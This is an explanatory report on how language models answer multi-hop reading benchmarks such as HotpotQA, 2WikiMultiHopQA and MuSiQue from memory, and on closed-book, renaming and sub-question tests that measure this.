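# Answering Multi-Hop Benchmark Questions from Memory, and Replacing Names to Prevent It

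## What multi-hop questions test and how memory can answer them

A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, and each fact needed for the answer is one hop. Researchers use these questions to test whether a language model can find separate pieces of information in a body of material and combine them. Some works count hops differently. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines a hop as a context that the reader has to consult, while *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark over about 40 million public files, counts documents. The counts often match because benchmark builders tend to put each needed fact in a separate document.

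The model receives each question with supplied context, which is the documents, tables, charts or other material that should contain the facts. But a language model also learns many facts during training and can produce them without a document. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This report calls them "memory" for short. A memory shortcut is a correct answer that a model reaches wholly or partly from memory on a benchmark designed to test its use of the supplied context. Memory shortcuts make the score overstate how well the model reads and combines evidence.

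### A worked example

Take an item whose supplied context holds a table of four films and a short passage on each director.

| Title | Year | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Get Out | 2017 | Jordan Peele |
| Inception | 2010 | Christopher Nolan |
| Parasite | 2019 | Bong Joon-ho |
| Roma | 2018 | Alfonso Cuarón |

- Alfonso Cuarón: Mexican filmmaker, born in Mexico City in 1961.
- Bong Joon-ho: South Korean filmmaker, born in Daegu in 1969.
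- Christopher Nolan: British and American filmmaker, born in London in 1970.
- Jordan Peele: American filmmaker, born in New York City in 1979.

The question is "In which city was the director of Inception born?" The intended route has two hops. The table links Inception to Christopher Nolan, and the passage on Nolan links him to London. Nolan is the bridge entity, which is the person, place or thing that connects one hop to the next but that the question does not name. A reader who has not found him in the table cannot tell which of the four passages matters.

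Most multi-hop benchmarks score answers with two metrics that *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defined for an earlier dataset of reading questions. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. For example, if the reference is "London" and the model answers "London, England", EM is 0. P is 1/2 and R is 1, so F1 is about 0.67. Both metrics compare only the wording of the answers, so a model gets the same score whether it remembered the answer or read it in the text provided.

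### Routes through memory

The simplest shortcut is to recall the final answer and ignore the context. A model can do this by chaining two remembered facts, one linking Inception to Nolan and one linking Nolan to London. It can also do it without chaining if the film and the city appeared together often enough in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to distinguish these two routes. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may reach the answer through her birth year, 1984, or it may say "United States" because that country often appears near her name. They judged 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset to be open to shortcuts.

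To measure only chaining, the researchers kept questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, and they did not let the models write out intermediate steps. When the best models knew both facts, they combined them over 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only around 6% of the time if it was a year. Models did much better when they could reason in writing, as current models usually can, so a model that knows both facts about Nolan should be assumed able to combine them. For judging a reading benchmark, it hardly matters whether the model combined the facts or went straight to London, because it didn't use the documents in either case.

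A model can also answer one hop from memory and the other by reading. If it has memorized who directed Inception, it can skip the table and go straight to the passage on Nolan. If it has memorized where Nolan comes from, it only needs to look up the director in the table. Either way, it gets full marks on a two-hop question by reading for only one hop. This is harder to detect than outright recall. A model that has memorized the director but not the birthplace will fail without the documents, and the failure looks like proof that it relied on them for both hops.

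A model can also guess, because it learns from its training text which answers are common for each kind of question. London and New York, for example, are sensible guesses for the birthplace of a famous film director. Yang and colleagues call this a relation-object shortcut. Benchmark builders found this problem early. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, found that most questions about an entity's country in their source data had the answer "United States of America". A system that always gave that answer would have done well without reading the documents. Welbl and colleagues removed articles about the United States and thinned out the rest until no single answer made up more than 0.1% of the dataset.

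### Three benchmarks made from Wikipedia

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are among the most widely used datasets for multi-hop reading. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) observes that researchers often treat scores on such datasets as a proxy for a model's reasoning ability, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still evaluates on MuSiQue. All three datasets take their text from English Wikipedia. Developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, so a model's training data probably included the supporting paragraphs. *Hi-Q* (2026), a study of retrieval methods, reports that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, could answer some of the questions in the study's test sets without any documents, and that stronger models answer a larger share.

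*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) started from the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. When one article links to another, the subject of the second, called a bridge entity, can usually connect a fact in the first to a fact in the second. In "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. Crowd workers saw both opening paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both. Other questions compare two similar things, such as two basketball players, which the builders drew from 42 hand-made lists. The dataset has 112,779 questions. In its "distractor" setting, the model receives the two paragraphs behind the question, known as gold paragraphs, shuffled among eight others that a word-matching search found similar to the question. Workers struggled to write sensible questions about highly technical subjects, so the builders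 took bridge entities from hand-checked categories in Wikipedia's lists of popular pages. This choice gives an extra advantage to a model answering from memory, because it is likely to know popular subjects best.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used a program to generate the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA. They combined the summaries of Wikipedia articles with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. The program chains two triples, such as (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan) and (Christopher Nolan, place of birth, London), and fills in a hand-written template. The lists used to fill the templates include film, director and place of birth, so the Inception question is the kind this method produces. The program also checks that the film's summary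 mentions the director but not the answer, and that the director's summary contains the answer. Other templates produce comparison questions, or questions that apply one of 28 logical rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather.

The facts needed to answer 2WikiMultiHopQA questions are public both as Wikipedia text and as Wikidata triples, but the text does not always support the triples. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the sentence that the program picked from Wikipedia mentions only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues wrote filters to remove such mismatches but still found eight when they checked 100 samples by hand. A model that remembers the missing fact can give the reference answer to such a question even though a careful reader could not justify it from the text.

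*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) builds multi-hop questions by joining single-hop questions from five existing datasets, all based on Wikipedia. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions. For example, "Who directed Inception?" has the answer Christopher Nolan, and "In which city was Christopher Nolan born?" mentions him. Replacing his name with "the director of Inception" gives a two-hop question. The two supporting paragraphs must differ, and the final answer must not appear in the first question. Chains have two to four hops. Crowd workers wrote the final wording of the 24,814 questions, each of which comes with 20 paragraphs.

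A short calculation explains why the builders then filtered so hard. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability p. It gets through k hops with probability at most p^k, which for p = 0.9 and four hops is about 0.66. Suppose also that it can answer the last sub-question without the earlier ones with probability r. That chance stays the same however long the chain grows, so at r = 0.7 the model does better by skipping the work. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted every question to meet a condition in two parts. Write M for a strong trained model, C for the supplied context, q_i for a sub-question and a_i for its answer:

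```
M(q_i with the earlier answer a_j blanked out; C) ≠ a_i   for every link from q_j to q_i
M(q_i; no context) ≠ a_i                                  for every q_i
```

The model must fail when it is given the context and "In which city was ___ born?", because otherwise it could answer without finding the director. It must also fail when it is given the full sub-question but no context, because otherwise it could answer without reading.

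The builders trained copies of Longformer, a 2020 language model for long texts, and dropped the sub-questions on which the copies did too well. Only 26.5% of the sub-questions that depend on an earlier answer passed the blanked-out test. The no-context test let through 74.5%. The last sub-question in a chain did not have to pass the no-context test, so "In which city was Christopher Nolan born?" could close a chain even if Longformer could answer it from memory. Such a filter also removes only the questions that the filtering model can answer. Longformer's failure on a question in 2020 or 2021 is weak evidence that a 2026 model will fail on it too. MuSiQue's defence against memory has therefore weakened with every generation of models, while its defence against skipped hops may not have.

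### Shortcuts in the context and memorised test items

A model can also skip a hop without using memory, if the supplied context makes that hop unnecessary. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) showed how common this was in HotpotQA. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. The model is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, and then that the bonobo used to be called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal, so the model can find the answer there without learning which animal the reserve protects.

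Min and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from two. It reached 67 F1, about level with the best multi-hop systems of the time. When they cut each question down to five words, beginning at the question word, it still reached 52. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one gold paragraph withheld, though the experiment did not rule out that some of them already knew the missing fact. The researchers also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 needed both hops. Another 35 could be solved in one hop because the distractors were too weak; usually, only one paragraph contained the right type of answer. In 26 more, part of the question was redundant.

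Stronger distractors helped less once the model had trained on them. When Min and colleagues picked distractors to fool their model, its score fell to 47 F1, but it rose back to 60 after retraining on distractors of the same kind. MuSiQue's filters were more effective. In tests by Trivedi and colleagues with equal amounts of training data, a model limited to one paragraph scored 32 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 65 on HotpotQA and 60 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

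Replacing names doesn't stop a model from skipping steps. If Inception becomes Film-2, Nolan becomes Director-2 and London becomes City-3 throughout the worked example, a model can no longer recall the answer. But if the passage on Director-2 mentions that he made Film-2, the model doesn't need the table, just as it wouldn't have needed it with the real names. And if only one of the four passages gives a birthplace, City-3 is the only candidate, so the model can choose it without working out who directed the film.

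In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can answer without the evidence for every hop, even after renaming. They deleted the evidence for one hop at a time and asked the same question again. Averaged over three current models, accuracy was still 65% on MuSiQue, 70% on HotpotQA and 75% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with between 81% and 89% with all the evidence. Deletion alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the missing fact or worked around it using the remaining text. A further experiment on 73 MuSiQue questions helps separate the two. With the original items, deleting a hop's evidence spoiled a previously correct answer only 23% of the time. With invented entities and rewritten evidence, the figure was 58%. It rose to 91% when they also added complete false trails, such as a nephew's manuscript in one museum beside the son's manuscript in another.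 The rewriting sometimes split a fact into several pieces, so the rise from 23% to 58% may not be due to the names alone. The last 33 points came from changing what else was in the context, so no choice of names would have produced them.

People also confuse a memory shortcut with memorisation of the test item itself, where the model has seen the question with its answer. The word contamination covers both, since it means that the training data contains either benchmark items or the sources behind them. Trivedi and colleagues give an idea of how strong the effect can be. They built a version of MuSiQue with an ordinary random split, so that training and test questions could share sub-questions, answers or paragraphs. A model that saw only the paragraphs, not the question, scored 70 F1 on it. The same kind of model scored 3 F1 on the real MuSiQue, whose training and test parts share none of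 these. That overlap arose within one dataset, but the training data of a model trained on web text can include whole items, because the development questions on which many papers report their scores are public.

Fresh questions prevent memorisation of items but not memory shortcuts. A model that knows about Nolan can still answer a question about Inception written this morning without reading the passages. Renaming works against both problems when the answer is a name, because a remembered answer such as "London" is now wrong. It is weaker when the answer contains no name. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, 31% of the answers are "yes" or "no" and another 17% are dates. If a model recognises one of those items despite the new names, its memorised answer is still correct.

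## Asking the questions without the documents

The simplest check for memory shortcuts is a closed-book test, which asks the same questions without the supplied context. In the worked example, the model would see "In which city was the director of Inception born?" but not the table or the four passages. If it still answers "London", it doesn't need the documents for that question. The share of questions it gets right shows how much of the benchmark it can answer by recall or guessing.

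The test needs no access to the training data, so anyone who can send questions to a model can run it. But the score depends heavily on the setup, so two closed-book scores for the same benchmark are often not comparable.

### How to run the test

The prompt usually contains the question and a request for a short answer. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, told models to reply in a few words without explaining, and cut replies off at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, put two example questions with brief answers before the real one and limited the reply to five tokens. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of multilingual models, used one prompt that asked only for a name and another that asked only for "true" or "false".

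Such prompts make scoring easy, but they stop the model from working through the hops in writing. If the main evaluation lets the model reason at length, the closed-book test must do the same, or it will understate what memory can contribute. The tester should also switch off web search and remove everything from the supplied context, including document titles, from the prompt.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may decline to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from how many facts they recall, reports that later versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus refuse far more often, which lowers their raw accuracy. A low closed-book score can therefore reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge. A model that declines without documents may still use the same half-remembered fact once it has some documents, so asking for a best guess on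 every question is safer. A second run that permits "I don't know" can then show how many of the answers were guesses.

Scoring needs care because models word their answers differently. Suppose a model replies "The film Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan, who was born in London". The answer is right, but only one of its twelve counted words is in the reference answer, so P is 1/12, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.15. Bottman and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5, which accepts "London, England" but rejects the long sentence. In part of their study, Fastowski and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the reference answer. That rule accepts the long sentence, but also "either London or New York". Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, first looked for an exact match and then had a language model judge whether the remaining answers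 meant the same as the reference. The judge agreed with people on all 200 examples they checked. The tester has to use the same rule with and without context.

Some correct answers will be lucky guesses, so the score needs a chance baseline. A model that tossed a coin on the yes-or-no questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which make up 31% of the dataset, and failed all the others would score 0.155. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its score s is then

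```
s = k + (1 − k)g,   so   k = (s − g) / (1 − g)
```

With g = 0.155, a closed-book score of 0.35 means that the model knows only about 23% of the answers. This correction is rough because it assumes that the model knows the answers to yes-or-no questions as often as the others. Questions such as "Which film came out first, Inception or Parasite?" raise the baseline further because they name both candidates. A tester can also measure the baseline directly by replacing the names with invented ones, since a model without the documents can then only guess. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked closed-book multi-hop questions about invented people and places and expected scores near zero.

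One run at temperature zero is a reasonable starting point. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. Fastowski and colleagues took questions that five models had answered correctly at zero and asked each question ten times at each of ten higher temperatures. Accuracy fell steadily, by more than 60% for some of the smaller models. A closed-book test at a high temperature can therefore miss facts that the model can recall. But a single run doesn't show whether the model gives an answer every time or only half the time. *GRASP* (2026), which presents a retrieval system for multi-hop questions, handles this by asking each question ten times at temperature 1 and recording the fraction of correct answers.

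The test should cover several models, including the strongest available, because a larger model may easily answer questions from memory that a small one cannot. It also needs enough questions to keep the margin of error small. The standard error of a score p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 0.41 has a 95% margin of about ±0.07 with 200 questions and ±0.03 with 1,000.

### The three tests in LastingBench

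*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines the closed-book test with two tests that keep the context and change the question. Its questions come from LongBench, a collection of tasks on long texts that, according to *GRASP*, has 200 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. *LastingBench* also uses MultiFieldQA-en, a LongBench set whose questions each concern a single document.

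Write L for the model, C for the context, q for the original question and a* for the reference answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a rephrased question q′ with the same meaning and a contradictory question q_con whose answer should differ. Each test treats one outcome as a sign of memory:

```
closed-book test:              L(q) = a*
rephrasing test:               L(q′, C) ≠ a*, although L(q, C) = a*
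contradictory-question test:   L(q_con, C) = a*
```

The closed-book scores, which Fang and colleagues report as EM, were as follows.

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
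| Phi-4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o scores highest on every dataset, though the much smaller Phi-4 ties with it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even the smallest models answer about a quarter of the questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue is harder for all the models. Fang and colleagues suggest that models had less chance to see MuSiQue in training because it is newer, and that its construction ties the questions more closely to the context. Age is a weak explanation, because MuSiQue also came out well before developers trained these models. MuSiQue's filters and HotpotQA's preference for popular subjects are better explanations.

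These EM scores probably follow a looser rule than the usual exact match, perhaps one that accepts any reply containing the reference answer. Under the usual rule, an exact match also earns full F1, so a model's average F1 can't be lower than its EM. In LastingBench's results with context, however, Phi-4 has an EM of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.23 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. LastingBench's scores can be compared with each other, but other studies' EM scores will tend to look lower.

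The other two tests gave less consistent results. The table below shows how often each model gave the original answer to a contradictory HotpotQA question, and how much its score with context changed after rephrasing. The study reports no contradictory-question score for Llama 4 Maverick.

| Model | Original answer to contradictory question, HotpotQA | Change after rephrasing, HotpotQA | Change after rephrasing, 2WikiMultiHopQA |
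|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.37 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 0.34 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.21 | −0.12 | −0.25 |

Fang and colleagues take the contradictory-question scores as evidence that models rely on memorised answers, but a model that misreads the question can also find the original answer in the context. For example, a model might be given all four passages and asked "In which city was the director of Inception not born?" If it overlooks the "not", it will read the passage on Nolan and answer "London" without using memory. If the scoring rule only checks whether a reply contains the reference answer, it will also count "Nolan was born in London,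 so the question has no single answer" as a failure.

The ranking of the models supports this objection. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 recall the most HotpotQA answers without context, yet they gave the original answer to contradictory questions least often. If the test mainly measured memory, they should have given it more often than most other models. On MultiFieldQA-en, GPT-4o gave the original answer only 2% of the time, compared with 19% for Claude 3 Haiku. Careless reading of the question explains this pattern at least as well as memory does.

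The rephrasing test is meant to detect memorised test items, since a model that has learned a question together with its answer may fail when the wording changes. It can't detect ordinary memory of the facts, which a model can use with either wording. On HotpotQA, seven of the nine models lost accuracy after rephrasing, though with only 200 questions the smaller losses could be due to chance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, three models lost accuracy, two stayed level and four improved, with Phi-4 rising from 0.63 to 0.80. Losing access to memorised answers can't explain these improvements, but GPT-4o may have made some of the template-based questions clearer.

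The two Qwen3 models are the best evidence for memorised items. Both scored 0.83 on the original 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, well above GPT-4o's 0.72, but fell to 0.50 and 0.58 when the names were replaced. Training on the dataset or on something like it would produce this pattern. Fang and colleagues conclude that leakage is much greater in newer and larger models. Their closed-book scores don't show this for the Qwen family, where Qwen3 does about as well as Qwen2.5 and the 32B models barely differ from the 7B and 8B ones. On HotpotQA, the Qwen3 models also lost no more than some other models did.

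Rephrasing has also lowered scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), most of the six models tested lost accuracy as the wording moved further from the original. The average drop in accuracy reached 0.20 in law and in ethics. Like LastingBench, the experiment can't separate the effect of memorised questions from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

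### Why LastingBench flagged most of the items

Fang and colleagues ran the three tests with one model, DeepSeek-R1, to decide which items needed repair, and flagged every item that triggered at least one test. They flagged 81% of the items in 2WikiMultiHopQA, 71% in HotpotQA, 61% in MuSiQue and 77% in MultiFieldQA-en. They then rewrote the contexts of the flagged items to contradict real-world facts.

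These shares are far above every closed-book score in the study, partly because three tests give each item three chances to fail. The study's algorithm also raises them because it differs from the study's description. The description treats a wrong answer to a rephrased question as a sign of memory only if the model got the original question right. The algorithm omits that condition, so it flags every item whose rephrased question the model gets wrong, including items that are too hard for the model in any wording.

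The scores of DeepSeek-V3, a related model, give an idea of how much this matters. On HotpotQA, it answered 39% of the questions closed-book, got 38% of the rephrased questions wrong and gave the original answer to 13% of the contradictory ones. If the three outcomes were independent, the share of flagged items would be

```
1 − (0.61 × 0.62 × 0.87) ≈ 0.67
```

That is close to the 71% that DeepSeek-R1 flagged, although no single test flagged more than 39% of the items. The test outcomes are surely not independent, so the true share for DeepSeek-V3 could be anywhere from 39% to 90%.

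The effect of difficulty is clearer on MultiFieldQA-en. DeepSeek-V3 gave the original answer to only 7% of the dataset's contradictory questions, but even with the full context and the original wording, it scored 0.36 under LastingBench's scoring rule. A detector with the same accuracy on the rephrased questions would flag 64% of the items for wrong answers alone. On MuSiQue, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.57 with context, the figure would be 43%. The flagged shares therefore mix memory with ordinary failures to read or reason, so they don't measure the share of items that models have memorised. The closed-book scores are better evidence of memorisation.

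### Closed-book scores from 2025 and 2026

Several studies of retrieval methods have since published closed-book scores, usually as a baseline for their own systems. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 questions from each dataset. *Hi-Q* and *GRASP* used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the differences in the scores below, though differences between prompts might.

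| Model | Score | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | EM / F1 | 13.1 / 21.7 | 23.1 / 28.8 | 29.4 / 39.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | F1 | 26.1 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | EM / F1 | 17.8 / 29.1 | 39.6 / 49.0 | 39.5 / 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | EM / F1 | 25.0 / 37.6 | – | – |

The scores for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 come from *Hi-Q*, and those for Gemini 3 Flash come from *GRASP*, which ran the model at its minimum reasoning setting. MuSiQue again has the lowest scores, but models can now answer some of its questions from memory. Gu and colleagues cite the 26% F1 of Llama-3.3-70B as a sign of how poorly the dataset now serves its purpose. GPT-5 does better still, with nearly twice the EM of GPT-4o-mini.

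Bottman and colleagues tested a wider range of models, twelve in all, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 524 HotpotQA questions that annotators had split into two steps. Accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.38. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers left out the largest commercial systems, so the top score probably understates what the best models of the time could recall.

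Someone who sees only a leaderboard's scores with documents might credit a system with finding and combining evidence, even if its model could do as well or nearly as well from memory and guessing. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.3-70B scored 41.9 F1 with documents supplied by Contriever, an older retrieval program, and 42.8 with no documents. On MuSiQue, BM25, a standard word-matching search, raised Llama's F1 only from 26.1 to 28.8. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 39.6 to 36.1 EM on the same 2WikiMultiHopQA questions when a simple search supplied documents.

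No closed-book scores on these three datasets appear to be available for the frontier models of late 2026. GPT-5, released in 2025, seems to be the newest large frontier model with such a score, and only on MuSiQue. The GPT-4o scores in LastingBench show that memory was already a problem for these benchmarks with a 2024 model, and they probably understate the problem today. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* offers some support for this. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has as much factual knowledge as an open model with about 4.7 trillion parameters, compared with about 2 trillion for a group of models that includes GPT-5 Pro, though each estimate could be off by a factor of about three.

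LastingBench used 200 questions and a looser scoring rule, so comparing its results with those of the later studies is not a reliable way to measure the trend. These differences could explain why GPT-4o's 0.27 on MuSiQue is slightly higher than GPT-5's 25.0 EM. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same questions with the same prompt and scoring.

### How much the two scores overlap

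A model's total scores with and without context don't show which items it got right each time. In LastingBench, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on HotpotQA with context and 0.41 without it, a difference of 0.28. These scores don't establish that GPT-4o needed the documents for 28% of the items, or that it used memory for the other 41% it got right with context.

Let b be the share of items that GPT-4o got right both ways. It can't be larger than either score, so it is at most 0.41. The two scores add up to 1.10, and since there is only one full set of items to share between them, at least 0.10 must count twice. In general,

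```
max(0, with + without − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(with, without)
```

where "with" and "without" are the two scores. The totals fit both of these extreme cases and everything between them:

| Share of items | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Right only with context | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Right only without context | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Wrong both ways | 0.00 | 0.31 |

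So of the 200 questions, GPT-4o got between 20 and 82 right both with and without context. Subtracting its score without context from its score with context gives the share it got right only with context, provided the context never spoiled an answer it could otherwise recall. The true overlap is probably nearer the top of the range, because a question about a famous person tends to be easy with or without documents. But distracting paragraphs can mislead a model, as Gemini 3 Flash's drop in score after a simple search suggests. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o scored 0.51 with context and 0.27 without. These add up to less than 1, so it could have got no questions right both ways.

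Knowing exactly which items a model answers correctly both with and without the documents still wouldn't show whether it used the documents or its memory when it had both. GPT-4o may know that Nolan comes from London and still find London by reading the table and the passage. Its correct closed-book answer shows only that it didn't need to read them. A model that fails an item closed-book may still remember one of the hops.

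Direct evidence shows that models use memory even when they have documents. *Hi-Q* reports that when GPT-5 rewrote parts of a MuSiQue question, it often named bridge entities that the search hadn't found. *GRASP* lists remembered knowledge overriding the retrieved evidence as one of the recurring causes of error in 50 wrong answers. In the *Hi-Q* case, though, the model had a reason to rely on memory because evidence was missing, and a model with the complete context has less need to do so.

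Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models ignore the context and repeat a memorised answer, which is the crudest form of the shortcut. They wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, then replaced the names, numbers and dates. If models were repeating memorised answers, their wrong answers to the new versions should often match the real-world answer. Across nine models, this happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the reasoning questions they failed. This is consistent with models mostly working from the text when they have it. But replacing "Inception" also removes the cue for recalling London, so the low rate doesn't show that the same models ignored their memory when the real names were present. Each question also concerned only one document.

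Besides totals, benchmark builders could easily publish each item's identifier, the model's replies with and without context, and the score of each reply, along with the prompt, model version and temperature. Readers could then compute the exact overlap, compare models on the items that none of them answered closed-book, and rescore the replies under a different rule. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, breaks down its results by reporting accuracy separately for 1,601 questions labelled answerable closed-book and 1,665 labelled dependent on source material. Every model configuration scored between 26.6 and 39.6 percentage points higher on the closed-book group. Part of that gap comes from the sorting, since questions that models can answer without help are likely to be easier for them in any setting.

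Labels for single items are less reliable than a total, because a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question looks just like recall. Repeated runs help when the guesses vary, but a model that always guesses "yes" will still appear to recall the answer whenever "yes" is correct. *GRASP* avoids a strict division between recalled and unrecalled items by giving each item a weight of −log₂(r), where r is the fraction of its ten runs that were correct. The weight is 0 for an item that the model always gets right, 1 for an item it gets right half the time, and about 3.3 for an item it gets right once in ten runs. A system therefore earns little credit for answers that the model could have given without the documents.

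## Finding which step of a question memory supplies

A closed-book test can't show how a model reached "London" in the Inception example, or whether a model that failed remembers one of the two facts. Testers can narrow this down by asking about each hop separately, choosing questions whose answers the model is unlikely to have learned directly, or removing the document for one hop.

### Asking about each hop separately

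The Inception question splits into two sub-questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "In which city was Christopher Nolan born?". The tester asks these and the whole question in separate conversations, so that no prompt contains an earlier answer. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table shows what each one means for a run without documents.

| Whole question | Director | Birthplace | What the pattern suggests | What it doesn't prove |
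|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | The model knows both facts | That it chained them, since it may link Inception to London directly |
| right | right | wrong | It guessed or used a direct link | That it doesn't know the birthplace, since it may have answered "Westminster", the part of London where Nolan was born |
| right | wrong | right | It guessed or used a direct link | That it can't name the director under a different wording |
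| right | wrong | wrong | It guessed, used a direct link or memorised the test item | Which of these happened |
| wrong | right | right | It knows both facts but didn't combine them | That it would also fail if it could reason in writing |
| wrong | right | wrong | It could do without the table | That it ignores the table when it has one |
| wrong | wrong | right | It could do without the passage on Nolan | That it ignores the passage when it has one |
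| wrong | wrong | wrong | It needs both documents | That it remembers nothing, since a document may jog its memory |

Benchmark builders should look closely at the patterns where the whole answer is wrong but at least one sub-answer is right, because they show partial knowledge that an ordinary closed-book test misses. The patterns with a right whole answer are harder to interpret. The whole question and the last sub-question have the same answer, so a model that guesses "London" for every British-sounding director gets both right without knowing either fact. The last sub-question is also easier than the whole question because it names Nolan.

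The tester then repeats the three questions with the documents. If the model names the director only when it has the table, it probably read the name there. If it names him with and without it, the test can't show which source it used. If the model answers the whole question with the documents but fails a sub-question, it may have remembered the answer, or it may have found it in the text without taking both steps.

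### What sub-question tests have found

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into sub-questions and gave them to three systems along with the documents. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, ran a similar test on ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset of questions about facts in a public database. They trained two models, UnifiedQA and RAG, on whole questions and sub-questions. UnifiedQA had to answer from memory, while RAG received passages that contained the answers to both hops, mixed with passages that didn't.

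The table shows the share of questions in each pattern, scored by exact match. Jiang and colleagues' figures are for composition questions, which have the same structure as the Inception question. DecompRC is one of the three systems Tang and colleagues tested.

| Whole question | First hop | Second hop | UnifiedQA, no documents | RAG, with documents | DecompRC, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
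| right | right | right | 24% | 46% | 31% |
| right | right | wrong | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| right | wrong | right | 7% | 9% | 19% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| wrong | right | right | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| wrong | wrong | right | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 39% | 12% | 12% |

UnifiedQA answered 33% of the multi-hop questions from memory. It failed another 28% but got at least one hop right. So for about two-fifths of the questions it failed closed-book, it could still have supplied part of the answer from memory.

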